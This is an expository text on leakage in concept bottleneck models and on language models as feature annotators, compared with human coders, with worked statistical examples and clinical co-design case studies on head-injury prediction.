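In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that training does not force every prediction through the concepts, although Koh and colleagues' design seems to. Training rewards an answer feature for containing the information needed to recover its concept, but does not penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, one number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

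Their remedy adds the missing penalty, which pulls each yes/no answer feature towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A blue breast and a white breast would then get nearly the same value on the question about gray.

The drop in accuracy under the penalty shows how much an ordinary concept bottleneck model had relied on leakage. In one test, the models had to predict an object's shape, and the list of concepts left out a fact about the object's position that was related to the shape. All the models estimated the listed concepts with 100% accuracy. The ordinary model also predicted the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.9% for the model with the strongest penalty and 24.2% for a model built on hard answers. About three quarters of the ordinary model's accuracy had come from information its answers carried beyond the listed concepts.

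Accuracy fell much less on the bird photographs, from 77.6% to 73.5%, where the concepts carry more information about the species. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a failure, since the remaining predictions depend on what the concepts mean.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite lesson from results like these. A list of concepts almost never contains everything that matters. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales can either use information from outside its list or make so many mistakes that few people will use it.

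The proposal permits "benign" leakage, which must meet two conditions. The model's internal description must keep all the information about the outcome that the listed concepts lack (sufficiency). It must also keep each concept's own information in a separate part, so that a correction changes only that part (localization). To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value.

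On the bird photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga cut the list to 22 concepts and compared a model that could not leak with one that had 500 extra, unnamed numbers. The leaky model was right 73.3% of the time and the other 47.6%. Both models estimated the 22 concepts equally well and used them similarly. Of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in both models. Two non-leaky models trained from different random starting values shared 4.5. Without the additional penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks under what definition of interpretability the leaky model is worse.

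One answer is that a reader can no longer foresee the model's predictions. Someone who knows all 22 concepts and their weights still does not know what the other 500 numbers will add, and those numbers account for a gain of 26 percentage points. Comparing the top five weights would not reveal this, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model limited to an incomplete list explains no more and predicts worse. This defence is reasonable if the unnamed numbers have their own columns, because readers can then see that part of the prediction is unexplained. It is weaker for the bird with the blue breast, because the 0.2 appears under the name of a concept and looks like evidence about gray.

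### Why a correct correction can make a prediction worse

Leakage can also make an accurate intervention worsen the prediction. Suppose the score for a blue-breasted species has an intercept of −1 and a weight of 10 on the gray-breast answer. For a bird of this species, the soft answer of 0.2 gives a logit of 1 and a probability of 73%. If a person sees that the breast is not gray and changes the answer to 0, the probability falls to 27%, because the change removes the predictor's only evidence that the breast is blue.

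In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied how often correcting a concept makes predictions worse. They proved that the two conditions for benign leakage do not prevent this, since a correction can increase the average error by any amount even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. The final rule may have learned to rely on a particular combination of a wrong answer and an unnamed number, so correcting only the answer can produce a combination that was absent from training.

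Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but people usually correct a few and stop. Verghese and colleagues drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts for the bird photographs and tested 512 random orders of correction for each. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. When they added a second penalty for any single correction that increases the loss, the share fell to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

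These percentages overstate the danger, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises at all. The largest rise averaged only 0.0054 with the first penalty and 0.0004 with both penalties. Harm increased as the list of concepts left out more of what matters for predicting the species.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found much larger losses in classifiers with machine-labelled concepts. They generated pictures of two kinds of fictional robot, told apart by body parts under a rule they had set, so they knew every true answer. They repeated the test on photographs of 25 bird species and of skin lesions. The program replaced the model's answers with true ones wherever this seemed likely to change the prediction.

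| Pictures | Source of concept labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | True values | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Robots | CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Birds | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |

In all three datasets, corrections helped when the concept labels were true or came from people, but not when they came from CLIP. The bird results, however, come from a single training run. On the skin lesions, correcting up to five of the seven concepts reduced the CLIP-based model's accuracy to about 60%.

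To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" the models by rounding their own answers to yes or no. The rounding didn't change what any answer meant, but accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points for the CLIP-labelled concepts, compared with 14.7 points when the program supplied the true answers. They conclude that the models had relied on leakage in the soft scores.

That is probably right, but a score of 0.6 can also reflect real uncertainty about whether a breast is gray, and rounding discards this uncertainty along with any information about blue. In the CLIP-based models, an intervention also moves the score close to the highest or lowest values seen in training, which could disturb the prediction on its own. The same ambiguity affects CHiLL, where hard answers gave worse predictions than soft ones. The size of that gap gives only an upper limit on how much the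 gradations leaked.

Corrections have limits even without leakage. Some robots had types of feet absent from the training pictures, so the list had no concept for them. With every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly and 92% of the others.

The source of the corrections also matters, even when average accuracy is similar. A language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and a simulated expert each answered about 80% of the questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible improvement and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees. That question needed correcting most often, and the language model did no better than chance on it. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers to that question, the results swapped too.

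### Hard answers from a model that never sees the outcome

When a language model answers fixed questions and a simple rule uses the answers, Skirzyński and colleagues count the combination as a concept bottleneck model. But the predictors in the earlier cases differ from most of these image classifiers because nobody trains the language model on the outcome. This removes one way for leakage to arise. A network trained on bird species could learn to encode the species in its answers, and eight yes-or-no answers would be enough, since their 256 combinations exceed the 200 species. A language model whose weights stay fixed isn't trained to develop such a code.

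Soft answers can leak even when the model giving them isn't trained on the outcome. LaBo, for example, uses CLIP's scores unchanged, and its LEAK scores were 0.81 on the drawn scenes and 0.42 on the faces. A score for "gray" may be higher for a blue breast because the two colours are similar. The final rule is trained on the outcome, so it can use that difference in its predictions.

Hard answers leave much less room. A hard answer that is right equals the true value, so it tells nothing new to someone who already knows that value. Hard answers can therefore leak only through mistakes. If a model gets a question wrong in a proportion $e$ of cases, its answer can leak at most

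$$h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits. For an error rate of 5%, this is 0.29 bits, while a yes/no outcome contains at most 1 bit. Random mistakes leak nothing, so the real figure is usually far below the limit.

The mistakes may not be random, however, because a language model reads the whole note and has learned from its training text what seriously ill people are like. Suppose, in the invented readmission score, that 5% of patients have missed an appointment and that missing one is unrelated to returning to hospital. The language model correctly answers yes for all of these patients. Among the others, it wrongly answers yes for 10% of those who will return and 2% of those who won't, perhaps because notes about sicker patients mention more appointments and more problems. If 15% of patients return, 97% of its answers are right.

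A logistic regression on this one answer should give the question a weight of zero. Instead, the answer is yes for 14.5% of the patients who return and 6.9% of the others, which produces a weight of

$$\ln\frac{0.145}{0.855} - \ln\frac{0.069}{0.931} \approx 0.83$$

The whole weight comes from the 3% of answers that are wrong, but a reader would conclude that missed appointments more than double the odds of readmission. The weight is so large because few patients have missed an appointment, so nearly four in ten yes answers are wrong. If half of all patients had missed one, the same error rates would produce a weight of 0.16. Correcting a wrong yes would also lower the predicted risk of a patient who is readmitted, as with the blue-breasted bird. Parisini and colleagues are right that hard answers and separate training remove the main causes of leakage, but "by definition" is too strong.

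Butler and colleagues and Benara and colleagues both selected questions by how much they improved the predictions. This can make the list of questions depend on the outcome, even though the language model has learned nothing about it. If a question's wrong answers happen to correlate with the outcome, the question looks more useful than it would with correct answers, so it is more likely to be selected.

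The odd weight on coronary atherosclerosis in CHiLL may be an example of leakage in real hospital records, if Flan-T5 tended to answer yes for sicker patients.

The definition of leakage suggests a direct test. People answer the questions for a sample of records, and a developer predicts the outcome from their answers, then adds the language model's answers to the same questions. If the predictions for new records improve, the language model's answers contain information that the people's answers don't. The people must answer carefully, because if they make mistakes that the language model avoids, its answers will improve the predictions even without leakage.

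The sample must also be large. In the invented example, 50 records, the number the radiologist labelled for CHiLL, would contain one or two wrong answers, too few to show a pattern. A thousand records would contain about 30 wrong answers, 14 of them among the 150 patients who return.

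## Human annotators compared with language models as a source of features

The test for leakage uses people's answers as the standard for judging the language model's, and supporters of these predictors can fairly ask why. Researchers have long fitted regressions to features that people assign by reading, as when a student codes a news report as a riot or a nurse ticks a box for "lives alone". Most readers call such a regression interpretable, although nobody can inspect the coder's brain. Supporters make a parity argument that the same regression should count as interpretable when a language model assigns the same features.

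### A double standard of transparency

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, defend a broader version of this argument, about decisions such as bail and loans. They think regulators overestimate how transparent people are and therefore ask too much of algorithms. People can state reasons for a decision, but they are often wrong about what led to it and may invent a justification afterwards. Even in court, a judge's view of whether a witness is credible is hard to appeal. Young (2022) reports a similar view from the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

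According to Zerilli and colleagues, we accept explanations from human decision-makers that describe their beliefs, their aims and the factors that counted most. They propose the same standard for machines, with stricter checks for higher-stakes decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. The readmission score does well by this standard because it lists its factors and their weights.

Defenders of a double standard reply that engineers can examine and change an algorithm's design much more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain, so engineers are more responsible for what the algorithm does and can reasonably be held to a higher standard. Access to the design helps less with a language model, because nobody can read the reasons for an answer from its weights. But a developer can run the model on the same note a thousand times, changing one word each time, without the earlier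 versions affecting its answers. A human coder would soon notice the repetition. Developers can therefore reasonably be expected to run tests on a model that nobody runs on a coder.

Critics of the parity argument also reply that explaining a system by its beliefs is only worthwhile if the explanation predicts what the system will do, a condition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a trained coder labels an event a riot because it meets the codebook's definition, we can predict the coder's label for the next event. When researchers swapped the definitions, the same explanation predicted Mistral-7B's labels badly. Newer models respond to definitions much better, so whether the parity argument holds may depend on the model and the question.

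I think the parity argument is right that interpretability never depended on looking inside the coder. But researchers trusted human coding only with safeguards. They trained the coders, had several people label the same texts, measured their agreement, and asked them about odd cases. Trust in a language model's coding should likewise depend on whether these safeguards still work when a model does it.

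### Which safeguards carry over

Human annotators who train together discuss difficult cases until they apply the codebook in the same way. A language model gets the codebook without the discussion and may follow it only partly. But annotators who train together can also learn the same wrong rule, so high agreement, even among people, does not prove that the labels are accurate.

Several coders help most when they make different mistakes. If three coders each get 10% of answers wrong, independently, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the same model answers three times and misreads the same notes each time, the majority vote is still wrong 10% of the time. Three different models may help less than it seems, since they may have learned similar habits from similar training text. People trained by the same supervisor also share some mistakes, so the difference between people and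 models is one of degree. That difference matters more as a model's use spreads, because one model can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

Accountability is harder to transfer from human annotators to language models. A nurse who ticks the wrong box can be questioned, retrained or disciplined, and knows this in advance. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people need such incentives because their motives can lead them astray, and that a machine has no such motives. This may be true of laziness or spite, but a patient whose record contains a wrong answer also needs someone responsible for investigating and correcting it. A hospital can assign that duty to a member of staff, whether a nurse or a model gave the answer.

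Either human annotators or language models may label more consistently. People tire and may code the same text differently a month later. A model running on fixed settings can be far more consistent, but commercial models sometimes vary. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, changed some of its labels when given identical prompts.

A company can replace the language model behind a product name without telling the hospital that uses it. Human teams change too, but a manager usually knows when a new coder starts. If the old model ignored cancelled appointments and the new one counts them, the readmission score still shows a weight of 1.2 next to the same question, but the weight now multiplies a different quantity. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping their own copy of an open model, or detect it by regularly rerunning a fixed set of notes and comparing the answers with the old ones.

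### Tests for replacing an annotator

Researchers often report how well a model agrees with the majority of human annotators. That figure is hard to judge alone, because individual annotators also disagree with the majority. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) therefore ask whether using the model would be at least as good as hiring another annotator.

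Their test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator, $j$, and compares that person and the model with everyone else. Let $\rho^{\text{model}}_j$ be the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as annotator $j$ does, and $\rho^{\text{human}}_j$ the share on which annotator $j$ agrees with them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both. The model beats annotator $j$ if a statistical test supports

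$$\rho^{\text{model}}_j > \rho^{\text{human}}_j - \varepsilon$$

The procedure repeats this for every annotator, correcting for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects that a model costs less than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, so a model can count as beating an expert even if it agrees with the other experts somewhat less often than that expert does.

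The study tested six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions and no examples, models passed in 25 of the 56 model-dataset combinations they could attempt. The task most like a question list consisted of yes/no questions about how climate articles framed their subject. GPT-4o beat all four annotators on it, although it matched the majority label only 80% of the time. On pictures of skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A model may therefore pass on a whole dataset while answering one of its questions badly.

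Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *AltRA-Test* with newer models and a test that does not require the same people to label every item. The test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, so if people agree at 0.60, the group that includes the model must reach at least 0.56, with enough data to rule out luck.

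In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Taking the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised the count to 95, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. Results depended heavily on the task, with every text model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, agreement was 0.90 among people and at most 0.61 when a model replaced one of them.

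One dataset of small photographs had independently known labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test meant being accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test, although naming the object in a photograph is simpler than answering most questions about a hospital note.

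Whether a model passes the test depends on which people it is compared with. Omar and colleagues warn that passing means little when human agreement is below 0.2, as it was in at least five of the 20 datasets. The average can also hide a model's failure against one group of annotators. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators together, but three of them failed against the Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect a mistake that the model shares with people. In Calderon and colleagues' version, a model that always gave the majority label would count as the best possible annotator, even where the majority is wrong.

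### What wrong answers do to a measured difference

These tests measure how well the labels agree, but interpreting a predictor's weights also requires knowing how the remaining errors affect them. The simplest case is a difference between two rates. As before, $C$ is the true answer to a question and $\hat{C}$ is the recorded one. The rate of the outcome is $p_1$ among cases whose true answer is yes and $p_0$ among the rest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of recorded yes answers that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of recorded no answers that are right.

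Suppose that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that among cases with the same true answer, those with a wrong answer have the same outcome rate as those with a right one. The cases recorded as yes are then a mixture of true and false yeses, and likewise for no:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{C}=1) = \text{PPV}\,p_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\,p_0$$

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{C}=0) = (1-\text{NPV})\,p_1 + \text{NPV}\,p_0$$

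Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{observed difference} = (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have missed an appointment. The model answers yes for 90% of those 100 (its sensitivity) and no for 90% of the other 900 (its specificity). That gives 90 correct yeses and 90 incorrect ones, so the PPV is 50%. Of its 820 no answers, 810 are correct, so the NPV is 98.8%. The factor is 0.50 + 0.988 − 1, or about 0.49. If 30% of patients who missed an appointment return to hospital, compared with 10% of the others, the true gap is 20 percentage points, but the recorded answers show a gap of about 10.

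The factor depends on how common the feature is. If half of the patients had missed an appointment, the same model would have a factor of 0.8, and the gap would appear as 16 points. A reader who ranks features by effect size will therefore tend to underrate the rare ones. The formula applies equally to people. A nurse with the same error rates would shrink the gap just as much, so the parity argument holds to this extent.

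Errors related to the outcome are worse, because they can make a feature seem related to the outcome when it isn't. In the earlier example of leakage, wrong answers alone gave missed appointments a weight of 0.83, although missing one was unrelated to returning to hospital. A larger sample only makes such a false effect look more certain.

When a model's errors are related to the outcome, no fixed correction factor can remove the bias, because the errors may exaggerate a real difference, hide it or reverse it, depending on which cases the model gets wrong. Researchers guard against the same problem in human annotators by hiding the outcome from them. They can hide it from a model just as easily, but this isn't enough for either if the note itself shows how ill the patient is.

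### How often machine labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors would lead a social scientist to the wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and counted an error whenever the two conclusions differed. They call it "LLM hacking" when a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether by accident or on purpose.

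| Source of labels | False effect found | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect, so it is not quite the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong, although people often quote it that way. For GPT-4o, it is half the sum of 26, 32 and 4, or 31.

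In these regressions the machine label is the outcome and the group, such as the party, is the predictor. Errors unrelated to the group would shrink a difference between groups to sensitivity + specificity − 1 times its true size and would rarely create one. Random labels produced few false effects, while GPT-4o, which is far more accurate, produced them in about a quarter of the cases without a real effect. Some of these false effects come from borderline results, because a hypothesis that narrowly misses statistical significance with human labels can become significant when a few labels change. To allow for this, Baumann and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until they were as inaccurate as a model's. On several tasks the models still led to more wrong conclusions than the random errors did, which suggests that the models' mistakes are related to the groups being compared.

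Highly accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task about short essays, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Agreement between the human annotators did not predict this risk either, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had removed ambiguous texts where annotators disagreed. Only five of the roughly 23 tasks with measured agreement had less than perfect agreement.

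Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as free of error, but a second team of coders would also have changed some conclusions. Without an estimate of how many, readers cannot treat the 31% as the extra risk of using a model instead of people. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones probably do better, though going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama only from 37% to 32%.

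Language models differ from human annotators more clearly in how easily a researcher can deliberately misuse them. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false effect for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and reversed 68% of the real effects. Even with only the seven best models, false effects were possible in 70% of cases. A researcher could also keep hiring new coders until they produced the desired labels, but Baumann and colleagues note that this would be too expensive on a large scale. Rewording a prompt costs almost nothing and in effect creates a new annotator. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

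### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Researchers can correct for a model's errors, including those related to the outcome, if people label a random sample of the same texts. Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods Baumann and colleagues tested, replaces each machine label with

$$\tilde{C}_i = \hat{C}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(C_i - \hat{C}_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. Texts that were not chosen keep their machine label. Each error a person finds in the sample also represents errors in the texts that nobody checked.

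Suppose a model answers yes for 1,800 of 10,000 notes. A nurse reads 500 of the 10,000, chosen at random, so $\pi_i$ is 0.05 and each error counts 20 times. The nurse finds 45 false yeses and 5 missed yeses. The corrected total is 1,800 − 900 + 100 = 1,000, or 10% of the notes instead of 18%. To compare patients who return with those who don't, a researcher applies the same correction within each group. The correction still works if the model makes more mistakes in one group, because the random sample will include more of them there too.

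Prediction-powered inference uses the same reasoning. A researcher runs the analysis on the machine labels, uses the human-labelled cases to measure how far those labels shift the result, and subtracts the shift. When the labels are inputs to a regression, as in the readmission score, the researcher corrects the sums that the fitting procedure computes from them.

Correcting the bias does not necessarily make the estimate precise. In the example, the 500 human labels alone would estimate the share of patients who missed an appointment to within about 2.6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is accurate to within about 2.7. The other 9,500 machine labels add no precision, because a model that is 90% accurate makes too many mistakes about a feature that only 10% of patients have. If the model were 98% accurate, the margin of error would be about half as wide. Confidence-driven inference,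 the other method in the study, reduces this problem by using the data to set how much the estimate relies on the model. It also directs human labelling towards the texts where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Baumann and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Simply replacing some machine labels with human ones left the rate of false effects at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average, using 1,000 human labels without any model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the full set of them also defined the correct conclusion.

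Both corrections assume the human labels are right. They remove the difference between the model and the nurse, so if the nurse also counts cancelled appointments as missed, the corrected figure will contain that mistake.

A weight corrected for the model's mistakes estimates how strongly missed appointments themselves are related to readmission, which is what a researcher or a hospital planning a reminder service wants to know. But the readmission score multiplies its weight by the model's answers, including the wrong ones, so it would generally predict less accurately with the corrected weight. A developer may therefore need to publish both weights and explain which one readers should use to interpret the question.

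### When the human labels are the problem

Human labels can be noisy, as they are for the bird photographs used in much of the research on concept bottleneck models. In the original dataset, a crowdworker with no special knowledge of birds labelled each photograph with 312 attributes and recorded how certain each label was. Koh and colleagues give the example of birds of the same species whose bellies some workers called red and others called rufous, a reddish brown.

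To reduce the noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left the 112 that many later studies use. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same procedure because it improves performance, but warns that it can make a model less fair. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that the vote introduces its own errors. These errors are in the processed labels that became standard, not in the original ones.

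After the vote, a photograph of a crow gets the label "black wings" even if the wings are out of view or partly white. By the definition used for language models, these human labels leak, because they carry information about the species beyond what the photograph shows of the wings. If no two species have the same list of attributes, the labels identify the species exactly, however little of the bird is visible. Researchers who score a vision-language model against these labels would even penalize it for describing an unusual bird correctly.

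This matters for studies that treat the processed labels as the truth. When a simulated expert "corrects" an answer about a bird's wings, the correction may give the final rule information about what is typical of the species, which a person looking at the photograph could not always provide. Part of the improvement from such corrections may therefore come from species information in the labels. This concern does not apply to Koh and colleagues' x-rays, for which there was no equivalent of the vote by species.

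Feng and colleagues compared human and machine answers on the bird photographs more directly. They divided the 200 species into families and set 37 tasks, each to tell apart the species in one family. Their method, BC-LLM, has a language model propose questions, answers them with GPT-4o-mini, and keeps or rejects each question according to how well it predicts cases the model did not see when proposing it. They did not tell the model that the task was to identify species. The version that used human answers chose from the 312 attributes people had labelled.

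| Predictor | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM, repeated search for questions | 68.0% | 61.4% to 74.7% |
| Attributes labelled by people | 65.8% | 59.1% to 72.5% |
| Language model's questions, without repeated search | 64.0% | 57.3% to 70.7% |
| Ordinary image network | 66.4% | 61.3% to 71.6% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. All the methods were tested on the same 37 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive, but a lead of 2.2 points is small either way.

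Even a clear lead for BC-LLM would not show that GPT-4o-mini describes birds better than people do. BC-LLM could generate any question, while the human version had a fixed list. BC-LLM also combines predictions from several lists of questions, which can raise accuracy regardless of who answers them. Without the repeated search, the language model's questions did slightly worse than the human attributes. The result does suggest that, on these tasks, a developer could replace the crowdworkers' attributes with a model's questions and answers without an evident loss of accuracy. To find out whether people or the model answer better, researchers would have to ask both the same questions about the same photographs and have a bird expert check the answers against each photograph.

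## What clinicians and lay users notice when they read the questions and answers

A readable list of questions makes a predictor safer only if its readers notice when something is wrong. Researchers have studied two groups of readers. Doctors and data analysts in San Francisco spent hours reviewing the questions a language model had chosen for two hospital scores, and had the model search again after each review. Members of the public recruited online saw a predictor's answers about emails or birds, and some could change any answer they disagreed with.

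### How BC-LLM searches for questions

The hospital scores build on BC-LLM, which did about as well as crowdworkers' labels on the bird photographs. BC-LLM keeps a short list of questions and tries to replace one at a time. A language model first describes every case in short phrases, such as "chronic kidney disease". The program removes one question from the list, picks half of the cases at random, and finds the phrases that best predict the outcome in that half after accounting for the remaining questions. Given those phrases, the language model proposes about ten replacement questions and answers them for every case. The program then uses the other half to decide whether to accept a replacement.

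In the simplest version, there is one proposed question, and the program accepts it with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{p(y_{\text{held}} \mid y_{\text{seen}}, Q_{\text{new}})}{p(y_{\text{held}} \mid y_{\text{seen}}, Q_{\text{old}})},\ 1\right\}$$

Here $y_{\text{seen}}$ are the outcomes in the half used for the proposal, $y_{\text{held}}$ are the outcomes in the other half, and $Q_{\text{old}}$ and $Q_{\text{new}}$ are the lists before and after the replacement. If the new list makes the held-out outcomes more probable, the program always accepts it. If the new list makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half of the time. Accepting some worse lists stops the search from getting stuck on a list that no single replacement would improve.

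Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data this search settles on the best list, even if the language model's proposals are poor. The best list is the one that maximises

$$L(Q) = \max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid g_Q(X), w)\right]$$

which is the highest average log-probability that a logistic regression with weights $w$ can give to the true outcome $Y$. The proof assumes, among other things, that one list is better than all others by a clear margin, and that the language model always has some minimum chance of proposing the questions that the list still needs.

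The theorem is about which questions the search selects. In it, $g_Q(X)$ stands for the answering model's own answers, regardless of how a reader would understand the question. If the model counts cancelled appointments as missed, then in the theorem "Has the patient missed an appointment?" means "Has the patient missed or cancelled an appointment?" The guarantee therefore covers bad proposals but not answers that differ from what a reader would expect.

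BC-LLM ties a question closely to its answers, as one of its tests shows. Feng and colleagues simulated an outcome from five known questions about patients' notes, such as whether the patient had ever smoked. They counted a question the search found as a match if the language model's answers to it correlated above 0.5 with its answers to one of the true questions, and then checked the matches by hand. The search kept several versions of the smoking question because the data gave no basis for choosing among them.

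Feng and colleagues tried to improve a hospital's existing score for readmission after heart failure by adding four questions about the notes. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, although with 500 test patients the 95% interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated each feature's relevance to readmission from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's questions averaged 2.5, and no other method's features averaged above 2.1. The clinicians also liked that some questions pointed to things the hospital could do, such as scheduling follow-up appointments before discharge.

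The rating sheet included a question about missed outpatient appointments, much like the one in the invented readmission score. But the sheet showed only the wording of each feature, without notes or answers, so a clinician would have given that question the same rating whether or not the model confused missed appointments with cancelled ones.

### Four rounds on head injuries in children

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method in which clinicians help revise the predictor as well as rate it. HACHI uses a simpler version of the BC-LLM search that keeps a replacement question whenever it improves predictions on held-out cases. After each search, a team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the questions and weights on a web page that also shows the model's answer for each patient and the patients it got wrong.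 The team then changes the instructions, the data or the search method and runs the search again.

The first task was to predict which children in an emergency department would receive a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury. Doctors want to find these children without giving every child a CT scan, because the radiation can cause cancer. The team included a paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They started with 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who did not, from two hospital campuses, and limited the score to five questions.

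| Round | AUC | Weight of each of the five questions, and what it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.70: loss of consciousness; 1.74: brain bleed; 1.58: neurological event; 1.23: whether the note gives a Glasgow Coma Scale score; 1.10: no seizures |
| 2 | 0.90 | 3.46: loss of consciousness; 1.50: normal Glasgow score and age of at least 2; 1.04: convulsions; 0.82: altered mental status; −0.65: cranial nerves working normally |
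| 3 | 0.90 | 4.34: loss of consciousness; 1.41: history of mild brain injury; 1.21: bruising at the back of the head; 1.07: changes in vision; −0.53: intact memory |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.58: unconsciousness; 0.73: altered mental status; 0.25: headache; 0.08: head trauma; −0.22: walking normally |

The first round's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team, and the questions showed why. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from a CT scan, so a score meant to help decide who needs a scan should not have that information. The team found that many of the children had been diagnosed at another hospital before being transferred. After the team removed patients with earlier scan results, 304 children with the diagnosis remained.

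Feng and colleagues call this problem data leakage, but it differs from the leakage in the bird photographs, where an answer about gray breasts also carried information about blue ones. The answer about a brain bleed contained exactly what the question asked for. The problem was which patients were in the data, so a doctor could find it by reading the question alone. A weighted list of words from the notes, with "bleed" or "haemorrhage" near the top, would probably have exposed it too.

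The second suspicious question was whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a measure of how alert a patient is, regardless of what the score was. The team concluded that the search had detected a note-writing habit, and required later questions to begin "Does the note mention the patient having...".

The next round included another question about the Glasgow score, this time in the approved wording. It asked whether the note mentioned the patient having a normal score and being at least two years old, and a yes raised the predicted risk, even though a normal score should be reassuring. One plausible explanation is that staff record the score mainly for children who worry them, in which case the question still measured how staff write notes. The required opening could not prevent this, because the answer to a question about what a note mentions always depends partly on what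 its writer chose to record.

The team did notice that the weight had the wrong sign. In response, from the third round on, their program accepted a question only if its weight had the sign that the language model predicted from medical knowledge. This made the list look more sensible, but it also removed a useful warning. In CHiLL, the odd sign on a lung finding led the researchers to a possible explanation in how radiologists write reports. The rule still accepts a badly answered question if its weight happens to have the predicted sign.

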